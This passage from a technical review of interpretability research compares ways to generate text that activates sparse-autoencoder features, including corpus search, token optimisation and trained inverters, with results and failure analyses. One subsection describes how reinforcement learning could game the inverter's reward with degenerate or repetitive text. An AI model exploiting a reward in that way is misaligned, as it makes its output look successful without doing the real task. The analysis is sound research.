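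Minimum firing counts also affect the result. For the uniform sample, De Schamphelaere and colleagues excluded only features that never fired in 60.8 million tokens, which removed 2 of 2,000. For the dictionary of 2 million features, they required 448 of the 512 test features to fire at least 20 times in 16 million tokens. The average feature in that dictionary fires about 500 times in that much text, so the minimum excludes only very rare features, which are also the ones an inverter is most likely to miss. A test that needs real activating passages requires some minimum, but researchers should say how many features it removes.

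A stricter filter keeps only features that already have a clear description. Meng and colleagues used existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. They first checked 200 random features from one Gemma 3 27B SAE by hand. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no clear pattern in common. Of the other 45, only 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate description.

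Meng and colleagues had good reason to filter their test sets, because agreement with a wrong description is not evidence that a new description is accurate. But their scores apply only to features that passed the filter, which are the ones existing methods already describe well. Testing whether generated text activates a feature requires no existing description, so this test can also include the features that the filter removed.

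Filtering a test set by the method's own success would be even more misleading. For part of their training data, He and colleagues kept a feature only if at least one candidate description led to text that activated it strongly enough. This is reasonable in training, where the describer needs good examples to learn from, but in a test it would leave many failures out of the results.

Features can also drop out later. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues asked a language model to describe features from the inverter's texts, refusals left only 456 of the 512 features, including 97 of the 128 in the rarest quartile. Counting each refusal as a chance-level result reduced the average detection score from 0.680 to 0.660.

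### Encoder or decoder direction

The target for a feature can be either its encoder direction, which is used to detect the feature, or its decoder direction, which the feature adds to the reconstruction. The two directions can differ considerably when features overlap.

Suppose feature A has the decoder direction (1, 0) and feature B has (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. To detect A without responding to B, the SAE can use (1, −0.75) as A's encoder direction. Its dot product is 1 with A's decoder direction and 0 with B's.

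If the target is A's decoder direction, text that activates only B gets a cosine of 0.6. If the target is A's encoder direction, the same text gets 0. The encoder direction is therefore the better guide to when A fires, but it can be impossible to match exactly. An activation along (1, −0.75) would need a negative amount of B, and SAE features cannot have negative activations. In this example, the highest possible cosine with the encoder direction is 0.8, which text gets by activating A alone.

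De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained their inverter on both encoder and decoder directions and used encoder directions for the 89% result. On the same 512 features of the larger dictionary, with eight texts per feature, the inverter activated the feature 46% of the time from the encoder direction and 50% from the decoder direction. This is surprising, because only the encoder determines whether the feature fires. Decoder directions may look more like activations that real text can produce, as in the example. The difference is small and reported without a margin of error, so it does not show that decoder directions are better targets in general.

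Both He et al. and Meng et al. give their describers the decoder direction. This suits a description of what the feature contributes to the model's activations, but such a description may fail a test of when the feature fires. For example, one feature in Paulo et al. makes the subject model produce words about reputation, but text full of such words might not activate it.

### What to report about a test set

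Readers need the following information to interpret a success rate:

- the subject model, the layer, and the SAEs that supplied the training and test features, with their dictionary sizes
- the number of features in each stage of training and in the test, and whether both directions of each feature stayed on the same side of the split
- the documents reserved for evaluation, and any text they share with the training data
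- whether the test features come from a known dictionary, a new dictionary, another layer or another model, and whether the researchers trained a new inverter for them
- how similar the test features are to their nearest training features, and how well a nearest-neighbour baseline does
- the sampling rule, the corpus used to measure activation density, and separate results for rare and common features
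- every filter and minimum firing count, with the number of features each one removed, including later refusals
- whether the inverter received the encoder or the decoder direction
- whether the researchers used any test features to choose settings or model versions

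## Generating text from a feature direction

Once researchers have a target direction, they need text whose activations align with it. They can search existing text, build new text by changing one token at a time, or train a model to write the text. These methods work for any direction in the residual stream, and much of the evidence about them comes from the activations of ordinary text rather than from SAE features.

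### Searching a corpus

The usual method is corpus search. Researchers run a large body of text through the subject model, compute the cosine between the direction and the residual vector at every token, and keep the passages with the highest values. De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched 10 million tokens of web text this way, using 64-token windows that started every 16 tokens. The model processed each window separately, so most tokens appeared in four windows, with a different amount of text before them in each.

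Corpus search returns real text, so it shows what activates the direction in the kind of writing the subject model normally processes. One scan can also cover thousands of directions, because running the model takes most of the compute and comparing its activations with one more direction takes little.

The corpus passage that best matches a feature direction may align with it only weakly, or for an incidental reason. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." It responds even more strongly to "i.e. for example", which people seldom write. It also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which a researcher would probably find only by scanning a very large corpus.

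### Changing one token at a time

Discrete optimisation starts with random tokens and improves them through many small changes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token text allows 600,000 single-token changes, which is too many to test at every step. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG; Zou et al., 2023) narrows them down by using the gradient to estimate roughly how much each replacement would raise the score. It picks the most promising replacements at each position, runs the model on a random selection of them, keeps the best resulting text and repeats.

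The results are usually gibberish, because nothing in the score favours readable text. Thompson and colleagues therefore added a fluency term in their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). For a text t, EPO maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ H(t)

Here f(t) is the activation and H(t) is the text's average cross-entropy per token, which is high when a language model assigns the tokens low probability. The weight λ sets how much fluency counts. With λ = 0 and a single text, EPO is the same as GCG.

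No single value of λ suits every feature, so EPO works on eight texts at once, each with a different λ. At every step it creates 32 variants of each text, and for each λ it keeps the best variant from the whole pool. After 300 steps, the researcher can choose from a range of texts, which *ADAPT* (2026) describes as running from fluent texts with low activation to disfluent texts with high activation.

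For the "example" neuron, the strongest text that Thompson and colleagues list is "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,", with an activation of 10.2. A more readable text, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", reached 7.3. At a level of fluency typical of real text, EPO's texts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the strongest passages from a corpus of 500 million tokens.

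EPO did less well on random directions in the residual stream. Thompson and colleagues drew 50 of them at each of seven layers and compared EPO with a corpus search of 100 million tokens. EPO found better-aligned text when any text was allowed, but corpus search did slightly better among texts about as predictable as ordinary writing.

Discrete optimisation needs no training, but it is slow and unreliable. One EPO run took about 200 seconds on a single GPU, because the model has to process every candidate text. The search also gets stuck. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron with different random starting texts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. One cause is that some words are two tokens long. Changing either token alone produces nonsense, so the search may never reach a better word that requires changing both.

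Later variants use other language models to make the text more natural. *ContextBench* (2025) introduces two. In EPO-Assist, a language model regularly suggests new versions of the current texts. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens with the highest activation and uses a second model to rewrite the words around them.

### Decoders that reconstruct the source text

Training an inverter takes a lot of compute, but the trained inverter can then generate text for a new direction in seconds, without a separate search for each direction. Early inverters learned to reconstruct the text that an activation came from.

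Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, start from the idea that an activation's information consists of whatever its possible inputs have in common. If "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" produce nearly the same activation, then the activation may encode that the subject is John, but it can't encode the leave or the dog. For a target activation z, they define the set of texts

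{ x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

where f(x) is the activation that text x produces, D is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The equivalent set for an SAE feature would be all the texts on which the feature fires.

There are too many texts to check them all, so Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer to generate members of the set. It learns to predict, token by token, the text that produced a given activation. Exact reconstruction would give only one member, so they add noise to the activation and sample less predictable tokens. They then run each generated text through the original model and measure how far its activation is from the target. This identifies texts that don't belong in the set, but not members that the small transformer never generates.

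Huang and colleagues ran one of their tests on a small transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because "v" occurs eight times before the bar. They took an activation from a text in which the model had to count the letter "g", which occurred three times. At one point in the model, all the texts with activations close to this one also had three "g"s to count. One layer later, the count was still three, but the letter varied, so the activation there encoded the number and had mostly lost the letter. A single text would not have revealed this, because seeing what stays the same requires comparing several.

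Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, scaled up reconstruction to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained an adapter, a small network that converts the activation at a text's last token into a few artificial token embeddings. An ordinary language model, the decoder, then generates the text from these embeddings and a prompt. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) defines activation inverters as this combination of an adapter and a decoder.

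Rep2Text is trained only to reproduce the original wording. At each position, the training target puts almost all the probability on the correct token and spreads 7.5% evenly over the vocabulary to prevent overconfidence. Rep2Text recovered about half of the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages. Its word-overlap score ranged from 0.46 to 0.64 depending on the subject model, while a language model rated the topic match at 0.86 to 0.92 out of 1. Much of the lost wording therefore made little difference to the topic.

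InverseScope (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) also looks for inputs that would recreate an activation. According to Zhao and colleagues, it uses these inputs to study which task-relevant features the activation encodes.

Training a decoder to reconstruct text teaches it only indirectly to write text that activates a direction. If the source text is "please don't stop now", training penalises the decoder for writing "you won't stop me", even if that would produce an equally good activation. With enough examples, the decoder can learn the range of texts that go with similar activations, but it never gets feedback on the activations that its own text produces. An SAE feature's direction also has no single source text. Researchers can pair it with passages that activate the feature, but only those in the corpus.

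### How a MAEM is trained

De Schamphelaere and colleagues add this feedback. Their inverter, the MAEM, starts as a copy of the subject model, Qwen3.6-27B. It learns first from existing text and then from the activations of text it has written.

The MAEM receives the direction v inside its own residual stream. Its prompt contains a placeholder token, and after the second of the model's layers, the program changes the placeholder's residual vector r to

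r′ = r + ‖r‖ v / ‖v‖

The added vector points along v but has the same length as r, so it is neither too small to have a noticeable effect nor so large that it overwhelms r. If r and v are at right angles, r′ has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them. The formula discards the original length of v, so the MAEM gets no information about how strong an activation was.

In the supervised stage, the MAEM learned to write the text paired with each of 8 million directions:

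- 4 million were activations from web text, paired with the 8 to 64 tokens that produced them.
- 2 million were encoder directions from the dictionary of 2 million features, paired with passages that strongly activate the feature.
- 2 million were decoder directions from the same dictionary, paired in the same way.

Training on the half with natural activations is much like training earlier inverters. After one pass through the data, the MAEM could write plausible text for a direction, which gave reinforcement learning a reasonable starting point.

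In the reinforcement learning stage, the MAEM wrote eight texts for each direction, and a frozen copy of the subject model read them without the injected direction. The main part of the reward was the highest cosine that any of the last 16 tokens reached:

s(v, x) = max cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the residual vector at token t after layer 42. The rest was a length penalty of 0.00025 for every token after the eighth. For example, a 40-token text with a cosine of 0.800 gets a reward of 0.800 − 32 × 0.00025 = 0.792. A 12-token text with a cosine of 0.795 gets 0.794, so it narrowly wins.

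Training then made texts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Each of the 300 steps used 2,048 directions and therefore 16,384 texts. Half the directions were natural activations, this time with up to 2,048 tokens of preceding text, and the other half were SAE directions.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not compare this procedure with purely supervised training that used the same amount of computation, so it is unclear how much of the MAEM's performance comes from reinforcement learning.

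### Why the reward needs no labels, and how a model could game it

A describer normally learns from descriptions that people or other language models have written, and these may be wrong. The MAEM's reward requires only a direction and the subject model, so researchers can train on any direction they can compute, including one that nobody has described. The scoring model also stays fixed, so training can't produce a private code between it and the MAEM, as it can between the two halves of an NLA.

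Reinforcement learning could still find text that scores well without being useful. Only the highest-scoring of the last 16 tokens counts, so a text that ends in "don't stop" could get a high reward even if everything before it were irrelevant. The reward also doesn't favour readable text. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which would discourage strange text, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues left it out. The EPO experiments show that odd strings can align with a direction better than natural text does.

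Another weakness is that the reward doesn't favour variety. If one kind of text aligns best, the MAEM can maximise its reward by generating only that kind, even if other kinds also activate the feature.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues acknowledge that degenerate text could align with a direction, and say that nobody has tested how far one can optimize this objective before the text degrades. The existing MAEM had a fairly short run of reinforcement learning after extensive training on real text, so its readable output does not show that the text would stay readable after a longer run.

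### Comparison on natural activations

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared the methods on the 486 natural activations from held-out web pages. Each target is the full residual vector at one token of a real text, not an SAE feature, so at least one text is known to produce it exactly. There may be no text that produces a given SAE direction exactly.

They scored each text by its highest centred cosine, which is the cosine after subtracting the average activation from both vectors to remove the component that all activations share. Centring can change the cosine greatly. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98, but if the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

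The number of attempts also matters, so they report the best-of-k score, which is the expected highest score among k texts. They calculated it from 64 texts per target by averaging the highest score over every possible choice of k texts. For example, if four texts score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the highest score is 0.6 in one of the six possible pairs, 0.7 in two and 0.9 in three, so the best-of-2 score is about 0.78.

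| Method | Targets | Centred cosine |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM, one text | 486 | 0.759 |
| MAEM, best of 8 | 486 | 0.822 |
| MAEM, best of 64 | 486 | 0.850 |
| NLA, one description | 486 | 0.567 |
| NLA, best of 2 | 486 | 0.612 |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 486 | 0.572 |
| Untrained Qwen3.6-27B with the direction injected, best of 8 | 486 | 0.191 |
| MAEM, best of 8 | 64 | 0.812 |
| EPO | 64 | 0.396 |
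| GCG | 64 | 0.390 |

A single text from the MAEM beat the best corpus passage on 92% of the targets. Injecting a direction into an untrained copy of the model produced a low score, so the MAEM's ability comes from its training.

The comparison with corpus search seems solid for this kind of target. Each doubling of the corpus raised the search's score by about 0.025. If that rate continued, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues do not assume, the search would need another ten doublings, or about 10 billion tokens, to match the MAEM's best of eight. However, the test suits the MAEM, because half of the model's supervised examples were activations from the same web corpus and its reward was nearly the same as the test score.

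The comparison with the NLA is less fair because NLA outputs are descriptions, and the NLA was not trained to write text that recreates the activation by itself. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compare two NLA outputs with eight MAEM texts because the total length is about the same. However, many NLA outputs quote phrases that resemble the source, and in the published examples the score often peaks inside these quotations.

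GCG and EPO probably did worse than they could have. They optimised the ordinary cosine, while the test used the centred one. For each target, they also produced each string from only one random starting text, although Thompson and colleagues had found that results vary widely between starts. In an earlier run on SAE features, with a different version of the inverter, GCG reached a higher cosine than the MAEM, so the ranking in the table may not hold for features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues mention this run only briefly, and it used different features from their later tests.

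The MAEM's advantage also shrinks outside English web text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested it on 21 other sources, including foreign languages, program code and mathematics, against a search of text from the same source. The MAEM did better on 12 sources, such as Russian, Japanese and Python, and worse on seven, such as Hindi, Thai and Haskell. Neither method was clearly ahead on the other two. This is still a strong result for an inverter trained only on English web text and directions from an English SAE.

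However, the inverter could not find text for random directions, averaging a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 on 512 of them. Most random directions probably don't resemble anything real text produces, so this may not be a failure of the inverter.

### What the cosine leaves out

A text can match an activation closely and still be about a different subject from the source. One target came from a sentence about breast milk that ended with "milk from different mothers contained". The MAEM's best text scored 0.88 and ended with "different mothers' guts contained different bacteria". It reproduced the structure and much of the setting but not the milk, so a reader who saw only the MAEM's texts might conclude that the activation was about gut bacteria. The best NLA output scored only 0.58, but it did mention milk, in the phrase "Different women's milk contained".

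The generated text can also be in a different language from the target's source. When the targets came from Czech web pages, a language classifier labelled 60% of the MAEM's best texts as Czech, compared with 85% of the best passages from the Czech corpus. In one published example, the MAEM's text was in Polish. The classifier may have mislabelled some of these short texts, so the true share is uncertain.

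A text with a low cosine can still be informative. In their experiment with small add-ons that made the subject model write certain words after a trigger, De Schamphelaere and colleagues also gave the MAEM the direction that each add-on writes into the residual stream. The MAEM's best texts had an average cosine of only 0.066 with these directions, about as low as the best corpus matches for random directions. Yet 85% of its texts contained at least one of the expected words. The passages from corpus search had a slightly higher average cosine, 0.088, but only 2% contained such a word. The 85% is an upper bound because the researchers tried both signs of each direction and kept the better result, but they did the same for corpus search.

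They also tested steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. For each of 334 concepts, a language model was given eight texts and had to pick the right concept from ten options. It succeeded for 95.8% of the concepts with the MAEM's texts, 92.8% with NLA descriptions and 61.4% with corpus passages. The MAEM had scored far higher than the NLA on cosine in the main comparison, but the difference between them here was not statistically significant, so a higher cosine does not necessarily make the text more useful to a reader.

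### Fluency

De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured fluency on 400 other natural activations by using a separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, to calculate how predictable each text was. The MAEM's tokens were on average about 8% more probable than those in the source passages. Tokens in NLA outputs were a fifth to a third as probable as those in the sources, partly because the descriptions are full of fragments and quotations.

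A second language model judged which text of each pair was more coherent. It saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. The MAEM's text won about 17% of the pairs, about 50% counted as ties, and the source won about 33%, so the MAEM's text was at least as coherent as the source in 67% of pairs. Passages from corpus search did about as well as the sources, as expected of real text. The subject model's continuations of the source passages were less coherent than the MAEM's text.

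Choosing the best of 64 texts instead of a random one raised the cosine from 0.80 to 0.87 without making the text less fluent. So the MAEM does not seem to score well on natural activations by writing strange text. The same test has not been run on SAE directions, which have no source text to compare with.

Discrete optimisation produced much less natural text. GCG's strings were about as unpredictable to the subject model as random tokens. EPO's fluency term helped a lot, but its strings still mixed languages and contained broken words.

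### Cost

De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured the time that each method took per target on an H200, a GPU for data centres:

| Method | GPU-seconds per target |
|---|---|
| MAEM, 64 texts | 3.35 |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 6.3 |
| GCG | 274.5 |
| EPO | 932 |

The MAEM's figure covers only generating the texts. It excludes the separate run through the subject model that scores them, and it excludes training, which used 8 million supervised examples and nearly 5 million generated texts. Training is worthwhile only if researchers want to invert many directions in the same model.

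The figure for corpus search is low because 512 targets shared one scan, which took about 3,200 GPU-seconds. For a single direction, GCG would take less than a tenth of the GPU time of a new scan, and it would still take less for up to about eleven directions. Discrete optimisation may therefore require the least compute for studying a handful of features in a new model, although the text it produces is awkward. For a whole dictionary, a single scan or a trained inverter uses far less compute per feature.

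## Checking whether the text activates the feature

A text with a high cosine may not activate the feature, so researchers also measure the feature's response directly. Measuring it is simple, but deciding what counts as success is harder, and explaining why some features never respond is harder still. Most of the evidence again comes from De Schamphelaere and colleagues' single inverter.

### Scoring one text

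De Schamphelaere and colleagues score a text as follows:

1. They convert the finished text back into tokens and add a fixed token at the start, because transformers often treat the first position differently from the rest.
2. They run these tokens through the clean subject model, without the injected direction and without the inverter's trained weights.
3. At each generated token, they compute the feature's response before the SAE applies its threshold.
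4. They keep the highest response, which is the text's peak activation.
5. They compare this peak with the threshold (1.5846) and with the corpus peak, which is the feature's strongest response anywhere in 10 million tokens of web text.

The clean model is essential because training could have taught the inverter to write text that activates the feature only under the inverter's altered weights.

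The response before thresholding is more useful than the SAE's final output, which hides near misses because it is zero unless the response exceeds 1.5846. For example, one feature responds to the word "perpetuate" and has a corpus peak of 26.89. The inverter's strongest text, which contains the phrase "the ability to be continuously perpetuated", reached 25.06. Four outputs from an NLA reached 19.45, 15.69, 13.66 and 0.18. The SAE would output zero for the last of these, but also for a response of 1.5, which is just below the threshold.

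The example also shows how low the threshold can be. This feature fires at 6% of its corpus peak, so "the text activated the feature" covers everything from a faint response to a very strong one. The corpus peak gives a sense of scale but depends on the corpus. Here it is the maximum over 595,404 overlapping passages, and searching more text could only raise it.

### From cosine to response

For an encoder direction w, a residual vector h and a bias c, the response before thresholding is

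a = w · h + c = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos(w, h) + c

Many SAEs first subtract an offset b, as in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025). This makes no difference here, because w · b is the same for every text and can be included in c.

A modest cosine can be enough to activate a feature. The median length of a residual vector at layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B is 84.5. Suppose that a feature's encoder direction has length 0.4 and its bias is −5 (both numbers are invented). A token with a cosine of 0.25 then produces a response of

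0.4 × 84.5 × 0.25 − 5 = 3.45

which is more than twice the threshold. Any cosine above about 0.195 would activate this feature. If the bias were −15, the same token would produce −6.55, and the cosine would have to exceed 0.49.

The feature's response also depends on the length of the residual vector. With the first bias, a token with a cosine of 0.30 and a length of 60 produces a response of 2.2, while one with a cosine of 0.25 and a length of 90 produces 4.0. The MAEM's reward is higher for the first token, although the second activates the feature more strongly.

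The MAEM therefore learned a slightly different task from the one in this test. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' code also includes a reward that keeps the length of h, which would rank texts for a given feature in the same order as the response does. They did not use it for the MAEM. Training with this reward might activate more features, but it could also encourage text that produces unusually long vectors for reasons unrelated to the feature.

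### Scoring several texts

Researchers usually generate several texts per feature, n in total, and report the best-of-k score, which is the highest score in a set of k texts, averaged over every possible set of k from the n. They generate more than k texts because the highest score from a single set depends heavily on luck.

With the scores in increasing order, s₁ to sₙ, the estimate is

best-of-k = [Σⱼ C(j − 1, k − 1) sⱼ] / C(n, k)

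where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) derives the formula by counting. There are C(n, k) possible choices in total. The score sⱼ is the highest in a choice if the other k − 1 scores all come from the j − 1 scores below it, which can happen in C(j − 1, k − 1) ways.

For the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 with k = 2, there are six possible pairs. The highest score is 2 in one pair, 3 in two pairs and 4 in three pairs, so the estimate is

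(1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 6 = 20/6 ≈ 3.33

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average. An older method can choose the same score twice, which wastes an attempt, so it gives a lower estimate of 3.13 for the same four scores. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) warns that this bias can make the method being evaluated look worse than it is. An unbiased estimate is not always the most accurate, so *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) also compares the two by their average squared error. The choice matters less with 64 texts and k = 8, because the older method still picks about 7.6 different texts on average.

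The same formula works for yes-or-no results. If each text scores 1 when it activates the feature and 0 otherwise, best-of-k is the probability that at least one of k texts succeeds. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simpler form for this case:

1 − C(n − M, k) / C(n, k)

where M is the number of successful texts. If 4 of 64 texts activate a feature, a random set of eight has a 42% chance of including at least one of them.

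When k equals n, the only possible choice is the full set of texts, so the estimate is the highest score observed. De Schamphelaere and colleagues generated 64 texts per feature, so their best-of-64 result for a single feature is one observation, whereas their best-of-8 result averages over billions of possible sets of eight texts.

### Results on an unseen dictionary

The main test used 512 features from the SAE with 131,072 features, which the MAEM had not seen in training. De Schamphelaere and colleagues report how often the best text passed each of three levels:

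| Result | 1 text | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activates the feature | 83% | 89% | 94% |
| Reaches half the corpus peak | 69% | 78% | 81% |
| Exceeds the corpus peak | 14% | 31% | 46% |

These are pooled probabilities. For each feature, the researchers estimated the chance that the best of k texts passes the level, then averaged these chances over all 512 features.

They also report per-feature shares, which measure something different. For each feature, they calculated the expected peak of the best of eight texts. This average was below the threshold for 11.3% of features and above the corpus peak for 30%.

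The pooled probability and the per-feature count can disagree. Suppose that sets of eight texts activate features A and B half the time each. The peak is 10 for A and 2 for B when the texts activate the feature, and 0 otherwise. Both features contribute 50% to the pooled probability. But the expected peak is 5 for A and 1 for B, so A counts as a success and B as a failure in the per-feature count. In the actual data, the 89% and the 11.3% add up to about 100%, but they need not in other tests.

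For 33 features (6.5%), none of the 64 texts reached the threshold. For seven features, the response never even rose above zero.

The inverter's results are weaker on SAE features than on natural activations, where a single text beat the best corpus passage for 92% of targets. For SAE features, a single text exceeded the corpus peak (the strongest activation among nearly 600,000 passages) only 14% of the time. The two tests use different scores, which may explain part of the gap. Natural activations are also easier targets because each comes from a real text. Still, the best of eight texts for an SAE feature typically came close to the corpus peak, reaching 88% of it.

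Some of the successes could be luck. The average feature in this SAE fires about once every 2,048 tokens, and the inverter's strongest texts for these features were about 34 tokens long. If firings were spread evenly, at least one of eight unrelated texts of that length would activate an average feature about 12% of the time. With 64 texts, the chance would be about 65%. For a feature that fires ten times as often, eight texts would give a chance of about 74%. Firings tend to cluster, so the true chances are probably lower. Still, activation is weak evidence when the feature is common, especially with 64 attempts.

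De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the results in a larger sample, comparing each feature's response to its own texts with its response to 15,992 texts written for other features. In 91.3% of cases the feature responded more strongly to its own texts, with a median response 5.3 times as high, so luck can't explain most of the results.

### How the failure rate depends on the criterion

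The larger sample is the uniform one described earlier, with 1,998 features. With eight texts per feature, the share of failures depended on the definition of failure:

| A feature counts as missed if its best text | Missed |
|---|---|
| does no better than texts written for other features | 8.7% |
| stays below the threshold | 11.6% |
| stays below 10% of the corpus peak | 12.4% |
| stays below 50% of the corpus peak | 24.6% |
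| stays below the corpus peak | 71.6% |

The first two rows imply that at least 2.9% of the features did not fire on their own texts but still responded more to them than to unrelated texts. For these features, the inverter's texts contained something relevant.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues say that a stricter criterion raises the failure rate "without changing which features fail". This is roughly true of the threshold and the 10% level, but not of the strictest criterion, the full corpus peak, which adds about 1,200 features to the failures. Their data show that these features are different. They measured how well a feature's rarity predicts failure, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.846 for the threshold, 0.768 for half the corpus peak and 0.579 for the full corpus peak. Many features that fall short of their corpus peak are ordinary features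 that one passage in the corpus activates exceptionally strongly.

The right criterion depends on what the text is for. The threshold is suitable for testing whether a text activates the feature at all, but a researcher who wants to learn from the text what the feature responds to probably needs a stronger response. *ADAPT*, which searches for activating text by changing tokens, provides some evidence for this. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly texts for 60 features of Gemma 2 2B showed each feature's known pattern. For texts from GCG, *ADAPT* reports a correlation of 0.645 between the raters' scores and the feature's activation, measured relative to its activation on the strongest known passage. Texts that activated the feature more strongly than this passage nearly always showed the pattern clearly, while weaker texts were less consistent. One likely reason is that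 feature directions overlap, so a text about something else can produce a weak response.

Half the corpus peak is a reasonable compromise, and it has a precedent. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that removes irrelevant words from an activating passage as long as the shortened passage keeps at least half the original activation. By this standard, the MAEM missed about a quarter of the features instead of about one in nine.

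### Which features the inverter misses

Most of the missed features fire rarely, but text that activates them is not hard to find. The 231 features that stayed below the threshold fired a median of 2,760 times in 60.8 million tokens of text. Their median peak activation in the corpus was 8.6 times the threshold.

What the features respond to is more revealing. De Schamphelaere and colleagues sorted the features by the content of their activating passages, without knowing which ones the inverter had missed:

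| Kind of feature | Features | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Template (fixed wording or layout) | 167 | 37.7% |
| Copy of earlier text | 32 | 34.4% |
| Numbers | 55 | 27.3% |
| List or table | 103 | 25.2% |
| Entity | 120 | 14.2% |
| Word | 818 | 4.5% |
| Topic | 191 | 1.6% |

The first four kinds make up 18% of the 1,953 features in this analysis but about half of the misses. All four depend on how the text is arranged. A topic feature for volcanoes would respond to almost any passage about volcanoes, but a list feature might respond only to the line break after the third item, so the inverter would have to write the preceding items in the right format. A copy feature responds to text that repeats something from earlier in the passage, so the passage must contain both the original and the repetition.

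A finer classification shows the same pattern. The inverter missed 57% of features that depend on the position of a space or line break, 41% of those that respond to a repeated sequence of three tokens, and 40% of those that respond to digits in a particular format. Each group has only 37 to 47 features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also report a ratio of actual to expected misses for each group, but these ratios don't match the overall miss rate of 11.6% that they say they used. For spaces and line breaks, they report 3.58 instead of 4.9. The percentages are therefore safer to rely on.

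The inverter missed 10.6% of the features whose strongest response falls on punctuation, a digit or a space, and 11.7% of the others. The difference is not significant, so the misses are not explained by an inability to write these tokens. A feature is hard to activate because of the context that its token needs. For example, many features peak on a comma, but most of them probably respond to what the sentence says before it.

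De Schamphelaere and colleagues found a similar weakness in their experiment with small add-ons, where they gave the inverter the direction each add-on uses to detect its trigger. When the trigger was a word, such as "Norway", 69% of the inverter's texts contained it. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the 512 texts contained it, although about a quarter contained some other number. The inverter could apparently extract from the direction that the trigger was a number, but not which digits it contained.

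The texts for missed SAE features also tended to be near misses, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues describe as text about "something adjacent". For example, the text for a feature that responds to an item in a recipe's ingredient list might be a paragraph about cooking. The texts were coherent, and their model-measured similarity in meaning to the feature's corpus passages was only somewhat lower than for other features (0.51 compared with 0.59, where 1 is identical).

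### Writing from corpus passages instead

The features that the inverter misses might be hard to activate with any generated text. To check this, De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave a language model 16 corpus passages that activate the feature, but not the feature's direction, and asked it to write new ones. On 492 features, with eight texts each, the language model activated 95.3% and the MAEM activated 88.8%.

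The writer did much better than the MAEM on features that depend on arrangement. Its miss rate was 12% for templates, compared with 34% for the MAEM, and 3% for lists and tables, compared with 29%. The difference was smaller for copied text, at 11% compared with 15%. Both methods missed almost no topic features. These figures come from the 512-feature set, where some of the groups are small.

With only one text per feature, the writer and the inverter each succeeded about 83% of the time. The writer gained more from further attempts because its texts differed more from each other. If the inverter's first text has the wrong layout, the next seven often do too.

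This experiment shows that a language model can write text that activates most of the missed features, but not that the inverter fails because it has only a direction to work from. The language model had examples of the kind of text it needed, so it could succeed by imitating their format without identifying what the feature responds to. It was also a different model from the inverter, with different training. A cleaner comparison would train the same inverter twice, once with the direction alone and once with the direction and a few activating passages.

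### Training on the missed features

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tried to teach the MAEM the features it had missed through further supervised training on corpus passages that activate them. In the first version, they trained it on missed features of all kinds. In the second, they grouped the missed features by type, trained on some groups and held out others. The third version added examples of features the inverter could already activate, a common way to stop a model from forgetting what it has learned.

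All three versions made the inverter worse. On the random sample of 1,998 features, where it had originally missed 11.6%, the results were:

| Training | Missed afterwards | Newly activated | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds of missed features | 25.5% | 26 | 304 |
| Selected groups | 39.6% | 21 | 581 |
| Selected groups plus familiar features | 31.5% | 19 | 417 |

In the second version, the inverter did worse after training, even on the 195 features in its training set, where its miss rate rose from 87.7% to 90.8%. On 49 features from the held-out groups, the rate rose from 89.8% to 98.0%. It rose most on the 1,754 features outside these groups, from 0.9% to 32.3%.

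This training seems to have gone wrong because the inverter largely stopped adjusting its text to the direction it received. Before the training, texts for the same feature were more similar in meaning than texts for different features, by a margin of 0.31 on a cosine scale. Afterwards the margin was only 0.02.

This is weak evidence about whether the missed features can be learned. A large model can normally memorise the passages for 195 directions, even if the directions contain no clue about the text, so a model that fails to do this has probably had unsuitable training, such as too few examples or a learning rate that disrupted its existing skills. None of the three versions used reinforcement learning. A fairer attempt would continue the original inverter's reinforcement learning with more of the difficult features.

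### Does a direction contain enough information?

De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the problem goes beyond their inverter and that some features are hard for any model that reads them from a single direction, because the direction does not sufficiently determine the context in which the feature fires. They argue that the MAEM learned from the subject model's own activations, which is about as direct as training can be. If the MAEM still can't activate a feature, a model with less direct training, such as an NLA, has no obvious advantage.

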